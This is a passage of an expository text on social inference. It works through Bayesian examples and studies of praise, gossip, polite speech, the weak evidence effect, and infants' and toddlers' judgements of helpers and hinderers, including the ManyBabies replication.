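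A reputation-aware authority may let an offender off because it fears half of its audience, and an observer who assumes the leniency reflects only the act will wrongly conclude that the offence was minor. No human data yet support the simulations. They generate predictions for experiments, such as when an authority facing a divided public should punish more or less severely, but they don't show whether real authorities calculate this way or whether observers would recognise it if they did.

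In *Divided We Act*, Dimant, Gelfand and colleagues (2026) tested how a divided public affects the people it might punish. They asked participants in a sample of 2,400 to divide money between recipients from opposing political sides, and partisan onlookers could punish them for divisions they made in public. The more polarised the onlookers were, the less equal the public divisions became, because participants correctly expected that they might be punished even if they were fair. If fair and unfair people both get punished, an observer who hears only of the punishment can infer little about how the money was divided, and even less about whether the divider cared about fairness.

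## Praise and gossip from people with an interest

A partisan who punishes fair and unfair people alike gives observers little to learn from, and so does a parent who praises everything their child does. Suppose a parent and a coach each praise good work with probability 0.9, but the parent also praises poor work with probability 0.7, and the coach with probability 0.1. If the work is equally likely to be good or poor, then:

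P(good | parent's praise) = 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.7) ≈ 0.56

P(good | coach's praise) = 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.1) = 0.90

The two praise good work equally often, so the difference comes only from how they respond to poor work. An observer has to find out what someone says about poor work to know how informative their praise is.

The parent's silence is more informative than the parent's praise. If the parent doesn't praise the work, the probability that it is good drops from 0.5 to 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.3), or 0.25. Criticism from a hostile evaluator such as a rival, like blame from Andrew when he had a grudge, shifts an observer very little. But if a rival who criticises poor work with probability 0.9 and good work with probability 0.7 doesn't criticise the work, the probability that it is good rises from 0.5 to 0.75. A self-serving evaluator can be lenient in some cases and hostile in others. A manager may overpraise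 the people she hired and be too critical of those her predecessor hired, so an observer needs to know what she stands to gain in each case.

### How selective a teacher is

Even young children notice whether praise depends on the work. Asaba, Hembacher and colleagues (2018), in *Young children use statistical evidence to infer the informativeness of praise*, first tested 86 adults, who watched videos of a boy showing two teachers six tracings of shapes, three neat and three that clearly missed the lines. One teacher called all six great. The other called the neat ones great and the rest okay. Participants then learned that a girl had made two tracings, now hidden in envelopes, and that each teacher had seen one of them and called it great. When asked which tracing the girl should enter in a contest, 87 per cent chose the one the selective teacher had praised, and 93 per cent said the teacher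 who praised everything was the one trying to be nice.

The researchers then tested 80 four- and five-year-olds at a university preschool. Each child first traced two shapes, and an experimenter put the tracings out of sight in envelopes. After watching the videos, 40 of the children heard that each teacher had called one of their tracings great. Twenty-nine said their best tracing was the one the selective teacher had praised. The other 40 only had to say which teacher was trying to be nice, and 33 chose the one who praised everything.

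Six tracings are enough to justify this choice. If an observer starts by treating every rate at which a teacher might praise good or bad work as equally likely, they will estimate a rate of about 0.8 after seeing three out of three tracings praised, and about 0.2 after seeing none out of three praised. Praise from the selective teacher then raises the probability that a tracing is good from 0.5 to 0.8, while praise from the other teacher leaves it at 0.5.

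The children could have followed a simpler rule and trusted whoever praised less often. In a second experiment, Asaba and colleagues replaced the teacher who praised everything with one who praised only the bad tracings, so that both teachers praised three out of six. Of 91 adults, 90 per cent still chose the tracing praised by the teacher who had praised good work, and so did 18 of 24 four-year-olds. Praise from the other teacher should count against a tracing, but the choice between two envelopes cannot show whether the children treated it that way.

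The children could see which tracings were neat. Someone who can't judge the work has to learn which teacher is selective from cases where the quality of the work becomes clear later. The tracings also show skill rather than values, but the same reasoning applies to a grandmother who calls all her grandchildren kind.

### What a polite remark reveals

The teacher who praised everything seemed to put the boy's feelings ahead of the truth. Most people want to be both kind and truthful, and Yoon, Tessler and colleagues (2020), in *Polite Speech Emerges From Competing Social Goals*, model how they choose their words. Bob has recited a poem and asks Ann how it was. Privately, she gives it between zero and three hearts. She can say that it was terrible, bad, good or amazing, or that it wasn't one of these. If she has only the two goals, the utility of a remark w is:

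U(w) = φ · ln P(s | w) + (1 − φ) · E(hearts | w)

Here s is Ann's true rating, and P(s | w) is the probability that a listener who takes her words literally assigns to it. E(hearts | w) is the number of hearts that listener expects, and φ is the weight Ann puts on the truth. The model also subtracts a small penalty for longer phrases. The table uses invented figures for a poem that deserves no hearts.

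| Remark | Listener's probability of zero hearts | Hearts the listener expects | Utility, truth only | Utility, kindness only | Utility, equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Terrible" | 0.80 | 0.2 | −0.22 | 0.2 | −0.01 |
| "Not terrible" | 0.05 | 1.5 | −3.00 | 1.5 | −0.75 |
| "Amazing" | 0.01 | 2.9 | −4.61 | 2.9 | −0.85 |

Ann should say "terrible" if she cares mostly about the truth and "amazing" if she cares mostly about kindness. With these figures, no value of φ makes "not terrible" the best choice, yet people often say such things. Yoon and colleagues explain this by adding a third goal, that Ann wants Bob to think she is both honest and kind. Bob can't easily attribute "not terrible" to honesty alone or kindness alone, so it suggests that she cares about both. In the full model, Ann's utility is a weighted sum of being informative, being kind and giving the desired impression.

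The researchers tested the model by asking 202 people what someone like Ann would say if she wanted to be informative, to make the listener feel good, or both. When she had both goals and the work was bad, participants more often chose indirect phrases like "It wasn't terrible". The full model explained 97 per cent of the variance in their choices. A version without the kindness goal explained 96 per cent, but a comparison that penalises flexible models favoured the full one by at least 50,000 to 1. Only the full model reproduced the preference for indirect phrases about the worst work.

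The instructions didn't mention making an impression, but this goal still had a weight of 0.62 in the fitted model when participants were told only to be informative, compared with 0.36 for information and 0.02 for kindness. The estimate depends on which goals the researchers included in the model. A later paper, *How to handle the truth*, derives indirect speech from truthfulness and kindness alone, by letting speakers choose how far to depart from the truth as well as how to phrase what they say.

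Bob has to infer both the quality of the poem and Ann's motives, just as people who see a punishment judge both the act and the authority. If Ann says "amazing", the poem may be superb or she may just be kind. If she says "terrible", Bob can be fairly sure that the poem is bad and that she is being honest, since someone who wanted to be kind would hardly say that. "Not bad" may be an honest remark about a decent poem or a kind one about a poor poem, so Bob learns less about both the poem and her motives.

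In an earlier study, *Talking with tact* (Yoon, Tessler and colleagues, 2016), 35 people read what someone had said about, for example, a friend's cake, and whether the speaker wanted to be honest, nice or mean. They then guessed how many hearts out of five the speaker would really give it. They discounted compliments from a speaker who wanted to be nice, but took "bad" from that speaker as seriously as from an honest one. The parent's praise and silence would lead us to expect this pattern. Another 45 people knew the true rating and inferred the speaker's goals from the words. The more positive the remark, the nicer they thought the speaker wanted to be.

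The model explained 91 per cent of the variance in the average guesses about quality and 82 per cent in the judgements of goals. It did worst with mean speakers. When someone who wanted to be mean said "amazing", participants took it as sarcasm and concluded that the cake was below average, but the model has no way to represent sarcasm. The experiments also made the task easier than it usually is, because participants always knew either the speaker's goal or the true rating, while Bob knows neither.

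### Why faint praise can count against someone

Evaluators also choose what to mention. If a referee who knows James well writes only that he has very good handwriting, an employer will suspect that there was nothing better to say. Psychologists call it the weak evidence effect when weak support for a conclusion makes people believe it less. Barnett, Griffiths and Hawkins (2021), in *A pragmatic account of the weak evidence effect*, explain it by what people expect from a speaker who wants to persuade them:

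U(u) = U_epistemic(u) + β · ln P(desired conclusion | u)

The first term increases with how much evidence u helps the listener reach the truth. The second increases with how probable u makes the desired conclusion to a listener who takes it at face value, and β is the strength of the speaker's wish to persuade. If β is zero, the speaker doesn't care which conclusion the listener reaches. If β is very large, the speaker always presents the strongest evidence available, so weak evidence implies that the speaker had nothing stronger.

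The researchers tested this with a game in which evidence has an exact strength. Five hidden sticks are between 1 and 9 inches long, and a judge must decide whether their average length is above 5 inches. Two contestants can see the sticks. One earns a reward if the judge says "longer" and the other if the judge says "shorter", and each may reveal one stick.

Suppose the contestant who wants "longer" reveals a stick of 6 inches, and all lengths are equally likely beforehand. If the contestant picked it at random, the other four should average 5 inches, so the expected average of all five is (6 + 4 × 5) / 5 = 5.2, which supports "longer". But if the contestant chose the longest of the five, the others lie between 1 and 6 inches and should average 3.5, so the expected average is (6 + 4 × 3.5) / 5 = 4.0, which supports "shorter".

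In the experiment, 723 people first predicted which stick each contestant would reveal from a set measuring 2, 4, 7, 8 and 9 inches. About two-thirds expected contestants to show their strongest evidence. All participants then judged a new contest, in which they saw one stick from the first contestant. When this stick was only an inch on the contestant's side of the midpoint, those who expected the strongest evidence moved away from the contestant's conclusion, with an average rating of 34.7 on a scale where 50 is neutral. The others averaged 50.1.

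The groups differed as the theory predicts, but Barnett and colleagues did not assign people to the groups. Those who expected weaker evidence may have differed in other ways, for instance by paying less attention, although all had passed attention checks. The comparison of models is less decisive. The model that used participants' expectations scored best, but its lead over the best model without social reasoning was small compared with the uncertainty in the scores.

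In some of the contests, the first contestant wanted "shorter", and the results were much the same. Weak criticism from an opponent should therefore count in a person's favour. If a rival who has worked with James for years can complain only about his handwriting, James is probably good at his job.

This reasoning works only if the evaluator knows the actor well and says the most helpful or damaging thing they can. If the referee has seen only James's handwritten notes, the letter is not evidence against him. A referee who worries about looking biased may also hold back the highest praise. Barnett and colleagues suggest that some participants who expected weaker evidence had this caution in mind.

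### Gossip over ten days

When people gossip, the actor is absent or doesn't know what they are saying, so the observer hears only one side. Dores Cruz, Thielmann and colleagues (2021), in *Gossip and reputation in everyday life*, studied how gossip affects reputations. They sent surveys to the phones of 309 people in the Netherlands four times a day for ten days. Without using the word "gossip", they asked participants about the latest information they had given or received about someone absent. Participants reported 5,284 exchanges and described 36 per cent as negative, 33 per cent as positive and the rest as neutral. About 15 per cent concerned someone breaking a social norm.

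Before the ten days began, participants had rated how much they valued 15 people they often saw. One question measured a welfare trade-off ratio by asking how much money they would give up so that the person could get €10. In 335 reports, participants had received gossip about the trustworthiness of someone on their list. The more trustworthy the gossip made the person look, the more participants valued that person compared with before, and the more willing they were to help them. But participants reported the gossip and their new opinion in the same survey, and something else may have changed their opinion since the first rating. The study also measured only whether participants intended to help, not whether they did.

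Participants made little allowance for the gossiper's interests. On average, they rated the gossip they received 6.37 out of 7 for truth, and they called 63 per cent of it definitely true. Their ratings fell by only 0.05 points for each point of conflict between the gossiper's interests and those of the person discussed. A conflict between the gossiper's interests and their own had about twice the effect, which was still very small.

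The gossip also came from a skewed group of evaluators. Participants valued the person they gossiped with at 71 on a scale from 0 to 100, and the person they gossiped about at 48. They valued the person they gossiped about roughly 21 points less when the gossip was about a broken norm than when it was about something else. So people tend to exchange stories with friends about the bad behaviour of someone they don't much like. An observer in such a conversation may never hear from people who would have defended the actor.

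### Can listeners tell when gossip is false?

The diary could not show whether participants were right to believe so much, because the researchers did not know which stories were true. Laboratory studies can check this, but the review *Four Puzzles of Reputation-Based Cooperation* notes that most gossip experiments give people no incentive to lie. Peters and Fonseca (2020) examined lying directly by having 320 people play trust games and send each other messages about other players. A sizeable minority of the messages were lies.

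A gossiper's own stake can influence what they report. In the experiments from *Nasty and Noble Notes*, people saw how somebody had behaved and could describe it to another player. Some had earnings tied to those of the person they described, so they could earn €6 instead of nothing by describing a cheat as a cooperator. Such ties made gossip more self-serving. We should therefore discount praise from someone's business partner as much as praise from a parent.

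Fonseca and Peters conclude in *Is It Costly to Deceive?* that people are good at detecting gossipers' lies, though they may not reward honesty. But observers also have to adjust their judgement in the right direction, and an experiment in *Evaluating mechanisms that could support credible reputations and cooperation* raises doubts about whether they do. Participants kept private scores of one another's reputations. Positive messages raised a score by about 7.4 points compared with neutral ones, and negative messages lowered it by about 5.1. When competition was strong, negative messages lowered scores by about 2.5 points more, and positive messages raised them by about 2.5 points less.

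This is the wrong way round if the sender is competing with the person under discussion. Rivals have a reason to run each other down, so a rival's blame should count for less and a rival's praise for more. Competition may have made participants suspicious of everyone, or more willing to believe bad things about people they wanted to beat.

### A warning or a boast

Testori, Dores Cruz and Beersma (2024), in *Punishing or praising gossipers*, examined how listeners judge a gossiper's motives. They asked 1,188 people to imagine a workplace where Casey says that their colleague Jackie misses deadlines, slacks off and is unprofessional with clients. In one version, Casey adds, "Please be extra careful when working with Jackie!" In the other, Casey adds, "I am definitely better at this job than Jackie!" Participants decided how much of $100 to invest in a project with Casey and with Jackie, and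 then said whether Casey had spoken to benefit others or for Casey's own benefit.

Of those who read the warning, 36 per cent thought Casey was being selfish, while 28 per cent of those who read the boast thought Casey was trying to help. People who did better on a test of trick questions, where the first answer that comes to mind is wrong, were more likely to recognise the warning as well meant, but no more likely to recognise the boast as selfish. A well-meaning gossiper therefore risks losing trust. Compared with participants who heard no gossip, those who thought Casey selfish trusted Casey less, but those who thought Casey helpful hardly trusted Casey more.

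Casey's motive also affected how much people invested with Jackie. Among those who understood the motive as the researchers intended, people who read the warning invested about $10 less than people who read the boast. Greater trust in a well-meaning Casey may not explain the whole difference, because the warning also told people to be careful with Jackie. Participants also named the motive only after investing, so some may have chosen one that justified their decision.

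People who heard Casey's gossip about Jackie trusted Jackie much less than people who heard none, even if they thought Casey was selfish. This can be reasonable, because Casey's motive weakens the evidence only if it would lead Casey to say the same things about a hard-working colleague. Someone who wants to look good by comparison may prefer to criticise a colleague who really is lazy. An observer therefore needs to know both how to recognise selfish gossipers and how often they invent faults.

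### Two opinions or one opinion twice

One way to deal with an unreliable evaluator is to ask someone else. If two coaches with the same habits watch different performances and each judges independently, praise from both gives:

P(good | both praise) = 0.9² / (0.9² + 0.1²) = 0.81 / 0.82 ≈ 0.99

If the second coach only repeats what the first one said, the probability that the work is good stays at 0.90, however many times an observer hears it. Often the second coach's opinion is partly independent. Suppose she repeats the first coach's opinion half the time and otherwise makes up her own mind. After the first coach's praise, she will praise good work with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.95 and poor work with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.55. Her praise then raises the probability that the work is good only from 0.90 to 0.94. Even if the coaches never speak to each other, the second one's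 praise can add little evidence if both saw only the same unusually lucky performance.

Praise from more people also doesn't easily make up for their leniency. Praise from two independent parents, each as generous as the first, raises the probability of good work to just 0.62. It would take praise from nine such parents to match praise from one coach.

Davis and colleagues never gave participants two evaluators' verdicts on the same person, but gossip researchers have studied whether people consider the number of sources. The review *Networks of reliable reputations and cooperation* reports Hess and Hagen's finding that people consider gossip more credible if it comes from several independent sources. Children also take the number into account, according to *Children are sensitive to the number of sources when relying on gossip*. That paper cites earlier research in which seven-year-olds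 acted on a single piece of negative gossip but not on a single positive one. That makes sense if people praise each other more freely than they criticise, because one compliment is then weak evidence.

In the Dutch diary study, by contrast, neither the number of sources nor the number of times participants had heard a story predicted how strongly they believed it. They believed nearly everything they heard, so extra sources could do little to increase their belief. Participants may also have suspected, often correctly, that all their friends had heard the story from the same person.

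An experiment could separate these explanations by telling participants where each evaluator got their information. One group would learn that two colleagues had each worked with George and found him lazy. The other group would learn that the second colleague had only heard this from the first. With the likelihoods of 0.8 and 0.3 from Andrew's case, the first group should put the probability that George made little effort at 0.88 and the second at 0.73. If both groups gave the same answer, people would be counting opinions without considering where they came from.

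## Helpers and hinderers: what infants and children infer from how people treat each other

Children too young to follow gossip can still watch how people treat each other. In these experiments, infants act as evaluators who see an act themselves, and researchers look for signs that they like or dislike the actor for it. Adults who judged animated figures for helping or hindering paid close attention to what each figure was trying to do. If infants do this too, people start judging others by their apparent goals before they are old enough to have praise and blame explained to them.

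In 2007, Kiley Hamlin, Karen Wynn and Paul Bloom reported evidence that infants prefer those who help others to those who hinder them. Infants watched a wooden shape with eyes try to climb a hill and fail. A second shape sometimes pushed the climber up from below, and a third sometimes pushed it back down. When an experimenter then offered them the helper and the hinderer, all 12 six-month-olds and 14 of 16 ten-month-olds reached for the helper. Infants showed no such preference when the shape on the hill had no eyes and never moved by itself, so the result can't be explained by infants simply liking upward pushes.

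Researchers have since tried other scenes. In one, a puppet drops a ball, and another puppet either returns it or runs off with it. Five-month-olds reached for the puppet that returned the ball and three-month-olds looked at it more, according to the review in Woo, Tsang and Hamlin (2026), *Eleven-Month-Old Infants Preferentially Look at Helpers*. Other studies found that infants prefer characters who comfort someone in distress or share things fairly.

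### One agent's utility inside another's

To say what infants might infer from such a scene, researchers need a definition of helping. Schlingloff-Nemecz, Pomiechowska and colleagues (2025), in *Young Children's Understanding of Helping as Increasing Another Agent's Utility*, describe it as an action whose goal is to raise somebody else's utility, either by lowering their costs or by increasing their rewards. The helper's utility therefore contains the other agent's:

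U_helper(a) = λ · U_other(a) − C(a)

Here U_other(a) is the utility the other agent can expect after action a, C(a) is what the action costs the helper, and λ is the same kind of utility weight as in the experiments with money. Tomer Ullman and colleagues built this idea into an inverse-planning model in *Help or Hinder* (2009). The observer must infer the climber's goal as well as λ, because a push uphill helps only a climber who wants to go up.

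Suppose the climber's utility is 9 if pushed up, 1 if left alone and −4 if pushed down. Suppose also that pushing in either direction reduces the other shape's utility by 1. These figures are invented. The table gives the other shape's utility for each action.

| Weight on the climber | Push up | Do nothing | Push down |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.5 | 0.5 | −3 |
| 0 | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| −0.5 | −5.5 | −0.5 | 1 |

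With softmax choice, β = 1 and equal priors, a single push up gives the positive weight a posterior of 0.82 and the zero weight 0.18, and almost rules out the negative weight.

An agent can deliberately help someone only if it has some idea of what they want. In 2013, Hamlin, Ullman and colleagues tested whether infants take this into account. Ten-month-olds watched a puppet choose one toy over another. Barriers then blocked both toys. One character opened the way to the toy the puppet had chosen, and a second character opened the way to the other toy. Infants preferred the first character if both characters had seen the puppet's earlier choice, but not if neither had.

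The same distinction appears in the model. Suppose the preferred toy is worth 8 to the puppet and the other toy 2. A character who knows this and has a weight of 0.5 opens the way to the preferred toy with probability 0.95, while one with a weight of −0.5 does so with probability 0.05. An evaluator who sees that toy become available therefore raises the probability of good will from 0.5 to 0.95. If the characters know nothing about the puppet's taste, both toys have an expected value of 5, so friendly and hostile characters both choose at random and the evaluator learns nothing about their values. Adults reasoned similarly about Nina, who seemed considerate for leaving Omar two cupcakes only if she knew that he liked them.

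This is stronger evidence than the hill scene that infants infer values, because the puppet gets the toy it wants whether or not the characters know its preference. But the evidence depends on infants' reaching being a reliable sign of how they evaluate the characters, and a much larger study has cast doubt on that.

### The replication in 37 laboratories

*Infants' Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers*, by Lucca, Yuen and colleagues, reports a replication of the hill study by ManyBabies, a consortium of laboratories that run the same infant experiment together. Thirty-seven laboratories on five continents tested 1,018 infants aged between 5.5 and 10.5 months, and the analysis included the choices of 567. In the social version, 49.34 per cent chose the helper. In a version where the characters pushed a lifeless object, 55.85 per cent chose the character that pushed it up. Neither figure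 differed reliably from 50 per cent, and the two did not differ reliably from each other.

If at least half of the 567 infants saw the social version, the margin of error on its result is at most about six percentage points. Even with that margin, the result is very hard to reconcile with the combined 2007 result of 26 out of 28 infants. Lucca and colleagues conclude that the preference in this scene is weaker than earlier work suggested, develops later, or does not exist.

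They also checked whether infants chose differently if they had watched until they lost interest, which suggests that they had taken in the show. They found no effect. The *Correction to "Infants' Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers"* (2025), which left the study's conclusions unchanged, gives a Bayes factor of 1.73 for this comparison, meaning that the data are 1.73 times as probable if there is no difference as if there is one. This is only weak evidence of no difference, so the show may still have influenced infants' choices more if they followed it closely.

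Hamlin was the senior author of the replication, so it was not the work of a rival group. Michael Frank, who founded ManyBabies, is quoted in PsyPost's *Are babies moral blank slates?* warning against concluding too quickly that the original finding was wrong. The ManyBabies laboratories used animated videos instead of the original study's live show, and the article notes that a change in presentation could affect how babies engage with the characters.

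Video cannot be the whole explanation, however. Woo, Tsang and Hamlin showed recorded puppet shows to 24 eleven-month-olds over video calls, using the scene with the dropped ball. Both puppets then appeared together for 30 seconds. Infants looked at the helper for 10.1 seconds on average and at the hinderer for 6.6, and 22 of the 24 looked more at the helper. These infants were slightly older than those in the ManyBabies study, saw a different scene, and only had to look, and any of these differences may matter. The researchers also cite meta-analyses that find an overall preference for helpers, but a meta-analysis can overstate an effect if laboratories don't publish their failures. The ManyBabies researchers avoided that problem by committing to their plan in advance.

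Even the eleven-month-olds had trouble once a puppet's behaviour varied. In a second experiment with 48 infants, one puppet always did the same thing, while the other did the opposite four times and then switched. Infants looked longer at the more helpful puppet (12.0 seconds compared with 9.6), and the difference was statistically reliable in the planned analysis. But only 27 of the 48 looked longer at that puppet, and its share of their total looking time was not reliably above half. In a third experiment, the inconsistent act came first, and 35 of 69 infants looked longer at the more helpful puppet.

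An ideal observer should be able to draw a conclusion from such a record. In the hill example, four pushes up raise the probability of a positive weight above 99 per cent, and a single push down lowers it to 73 per cent. The result is the same if the push down comes first, because Bayes' rule multiplies the same likelihoods in either order. Infants apparently do not combine the evidence this way. It is unclear whether they rely too much on first impressions, as adults often do, because 27 of 48 and 35 of 69 are not very different.

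### Liking a helper and understanding help

An infant who doesn't reach for the helper may have missed what the climber wanted, or she may have understood it and had no particular wish to hold the helper. The ManyBabies result is therefore evidence against a preference for the helper in the hill scene, but it doesn't show whether the infants inferred the climber's goal.

Infants can also prefer the helper without understanding help. In many of the shows, the climber or puppet looks happy only when it receives help, and the helper moves in step with it. *Infants and toddlers leverage their understanding of action goals to evaluate agents* (Woo and Spelke, 2023) notes that infants may therefore prefer the more sociable character, regardless of how it affected anyone's goal. Powell and Spelke have proposed that infants may at first see helping as imitation, because the helper in the hill scene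 repeats the climber's upward movement.

Researchers usually study what infants expect by measuring how long they look at an event, since infants tend to look longer at something surprising. Schlingloff-Nemecz and colleagues used this method with 12-month-olds to study a kind of help that does not look like imitation. A yellow circle was trying to reach a strawberry behind a wall. It took a long way round when it was alone, but when a green square was present, the square opened a gap in the wall and the circle took a short cut. Each of three experiments then showed 24 infants two new events, one that fitted what they had seen and one that did not.

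| What the infants compared | Looking time, fitting event | Looking time, other event | Bayes factor for a difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| The square opens a shorter or a longer path | 17.8 s | 20.8 s | 0.54 |
| The square removes an obstacle from the circle's path or one that is not in the way | 16.4 s | 15.9 s | 0.11 |
| The circle goes straight to the strawberry or makes a needless detour | 10.0 s | 17.3 s | 324 |

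The third result shows that infants understood the circle's goal and expected the circle to reach it efficiently. Yet they were not surprised when the square moved an obstacle that made no difference to the circle. A Bayes factor of 0.11 means that the data are about nine times as probable if infants have no expectation here as if they have one. Infants apparently did not infer that the square wanted to make the circle's goal easier to reach.

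This counts against the idea that one-year-olds think of helping as raising another agent's utility, at least when the agent could have managed alone. The circle always got its strawberry in the end, but infants may recognise help more readily when the agent would otherwise fail, as the climber would.

The researchers therefore gave three-year-olds two tasks. When the children could clear one of two paths for someone, they did not reliably choose the one that saved the most effort. But when they watched two characters move obstacles and were asked which one had helped, they picked the one that had made the journey easier. By this age, children seem to judge help by how much effort it saves the other person, even if they don't use this to choose the most helpful action. Perhaps in the first task they thought that clearing either path was helpful enough. The imitation account does not easily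 explain the second result, because both characters did much the same thing.

### Help where it is most needed

Children also consider how hard it would be for someone to help. In an experiment by Jara-Ettinger, Tenenbaum and Schulz, two-year-olds thought a competent character who refused to help was less nice than an incompetent one who refused. By the same reasoning, a strong person's refusal to carry a couch is worse than a weak person's.

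Woo, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Toddlers Prefer Agents Who Help Those Facing Harder Tasks*, varied how much the recipient needed help. In their first experiment, 16-month-olds watched two red circles push boulders up hills of medium steepness. Then one circle faced a steeper hill and the other a gentler one, which it could evidently have climbed alone. One helper always pushed the circle on the steep hill, and another always pushed the one on the gentle hill. Fifteen of 20 toddlers reached for the helper on the steep hill. They had looked equally long at both kinds of help, so they probably did not choose that helper just because its behaviour surprised them.

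The researchers ran two further experiments, bringing the total to 94 toddlers, to test whether toddlers simply admire a character who takes on a steep hill. One included a comparison in which characters pushed boulders on the same two hills but nobody was trying to climb. In the other, the two circles faced equally hard tasks but one was weaker. Toddlers looked more at the character that helped the weaker circle, a preference that admiration for taking on the steeper hill cannot explain.

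A helper's values are harder to infer from its choice of whom to help. Suppose a push takes the helper the same effort on either hill, but saves the circle 8 units of effort on the steep hill and 3 on the gentle one. A helper who values both circles equally will go to the steep hill. A helper who chooses the gentle hill must value the circle there at least 8/3 times as much as the other, unless it has made a mistake. The toddlers may therefore have preferred a character that cared about need to one that seemed to have a favourite. Woo and colleagues did not test this interpretation, but it raises the question of whether young children attribute helping to a character's general kindness or to its feelings about a particular individual.

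### A kind character or a friend

People who see someone help may infer that the helper tends to treat others well (a good disposition) or that the helper has a relationship with the person helped. Researchers have often taken infants' preference for helpers as a sign that they infer a good disposition. In *Infants use helping to infer the existence and strength of caring relationships*, Pepe, Woo and colleagues (2026) argue that preferences cannot show which inference infants make, because an infant might also like a helper for being a loyal friend to someone. The two inferences lead to different expectations about what the helper will do next, so the researchers measured those expectations in four experiments, each with 52 infants aged 14 or 15 months.

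In the first, infants saw one character help a yellow ball push a boulder uphill three times, and another push the ball and boulder back down three times. In a new scene, a wall blocked the ball's way to a platform, and either the helper or the hinderer moved the wall aside. Infants looked for 20.9 seconds when the hinderer moved it and 17.2 seconds when the helper did. They apparently expected the helper to keep helping, even though moving a wall looks very different from pushing a boulder.

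The second experiment was the same except that a new character, a lavender cone, needed the wall moved. This time infants looked about equally long whether the former helper or the former hinderer moved it (19.6 and 19.4 seconds). The difference between the two experiments was statistically reliable. If infants had inferred that one character was kind and the other mean, they should have been surprised to see the mean one help the cone.

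That argument depends on infants failing to show an expectation, which could have happened for other reasons. Perhaps they inferred kindness but lost track of it when the characters changed. In the third experiment, the helper could assist either its old partner or a newcomer, and infants again looked about equally long at both choices (18.3 and 18.0 seconds). This does not fit the simplest version of the relationship account, which predicts that infants would expect the helper to be loyal to its old partner. Pepe and colleagues suggest that infants allowed that the helper might care even more about the newcomer.

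The fourth experiment provided the positive evidence that the others lacked. A helper stood above three alleys, each with room for a character who could not reach a ball. Infants saw it help A when A was alone, help B instead of A, and help C instead of B. Each event happened three times, so all three characters received the same amount of help. Then A and C appeared together for the first time. Infants looked longer when the helper chose A (8.7 seconds) than when it chose C (7.4 seconds), so they apparently expected it to choose C.

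General kindness cannot produce this expectation, because a kind helper has no reason to prefer C. A count of who received help cannot produce it either. If the helper's weights on the three characters are λ_A, λ_B and λ_C, and each needs the ball equally, its choices imply that λ_B > λ_A and λ_C > λ_B, and therefore λ_C > λ_A. But infants could reach the same conclusion with a simple ranking, so the experiment does not show that they judge how much more the helper cares about one character than another.

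These results also affect how we should interpret the failed replications. One-year-olds can form systematic expectations about who will help whom, so a lack of preference for helpers at this age does not show that they fail to understand helping. The ManyBabies infants were younger, however, and may not form such expectations.

Other evidence suggests that infants infer dispositions. Infants usually expect people to share equally, but in several studies they did not expect this of characters who had hindered someone, even when the recipients were new. Pepe and colleagues reply that infants did not expect hinderers to be unfair either. They suggest that infants may see the person dividing things up as a leader or caregiver, and may doubt that someone who gets on badly with others would have that role. This explanation is possible but untested. Woo, Tsang and Hamlin give more weight to the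 studies with new recipients and think that infants may infer traits as well as relationships.

### Relationships as part of the surroundings

In the alleys, a relationship could be a single number, the weight the helper puts on someone's welfare. That number doesn't capture formality, since two colleagues may badly want each other to succeed and still be on formal terms. Chen and colleagues, who proposed the formula for discomfort, treat a relationship as part of the surroundings in which people act, so a formal relationship makes some actions awkward much as a high wall makes a route tiring. In their model, an observer who sees what two people do together infers how much they wanted the result, how much effort the alternatives would have taken, and how close the two are.

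These explanations compete. Suppose two people with one burrito can take bites in turn or fetch a knife to cut it. As in the earlier example, sharing bites causes 2 units of discomfort for a close pair and 6 for a distant one. If the knife takes 1 unit of effort to fetch, a close pair will share bites with probability 0.27 and a distant pair with probability 0.007. An observer who starts undecided and sees them share bites should then be 98 per cent sure that they are close. If the knife takes 8 units, either pair will probably share bites, and the observer should be only 53 per cent sure.

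Chen and colleagues tested the model in six experiments with 1,554 people, who read stories about everyday situations and inferred desires, physical circumstances or relationships. They report that the model captured all three kinds of inference. They compared it with one model that leaves out discomfort and another that treats vulnerable actions as a direct sign of closeness, whatever the alternatives. They cross-validated all three models.

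A language model supplied the alternative actions for each story and rated their effort and risk. This let the researchers use ordinary situations instead of grids, but it makes the test harder to interpret. The model may have already learned from human writing to associate shared food with couples, and that association could affect its ratings and therefore the predictions. The participants read about the relationships, so the experiments do not show that infants reason about discomfort in this way.

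### From one act to a general value

If people can help out of kindness or because of a relationship, an observer learns little from one act of helping about how the helper treats people in general. Suppose the observer's prior probabilities are 0.2 that Carla is kind to everyone, 0.2 that she is fond only of George, and 0.6 that she is neither. She helps someone with probability 0.8 if she is kind or is fond of that person, and otherwise with probability 0.2. The observer knows she has no special tie to Amanda.

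| What the observer has seen | Carla is kind to everyone | Carla is fond only of George | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| She helps George once | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.27 |
| She helps George three times | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.02 |
| She helps George once and Amanda once | 0.70 | 0.17 | 0.13 |

However often Carla helps George, an observer can't tell whether she is kind in general or just fond of George, because both explanations predict her help equally well. Seeing her help Amanda once would tell the observer more than seeing her help George any number of additional times.

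The infants in the first two experiments by Pepe and colleagues correspond to the third row, since they had seen three acts of help for a single recipient. With these priors, they should still have expected the former helper to give the newcomer somewhat more help, because general kindness had become more likely too. They showed no such expectation, which suggests that they consider relationships a much more common reason for helping than kindness, or that the effect was too small to detect with 52 infants. The researchers think that infants might infer a disposition after seeing someone help many different characters or make a very large sacrifice to help. Fairness might also be better evidence of a disposition than helping, because a fair person avoids having favourites.

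Adults' evaluations depend on relationships too. Pepe and colleagues cite research in which participants who normally prefer kind characters came to prefer unkind ones who mistreated the participants' rivals. So if Alice tells Bob that Carla is kind, Bob should find out whom Carla was kind to. If Carla helped Alice move house, she may be kind to everyone or just fond of Alice. Bob has better reason to expect Carla's help if Alice saw her help a stranger move.
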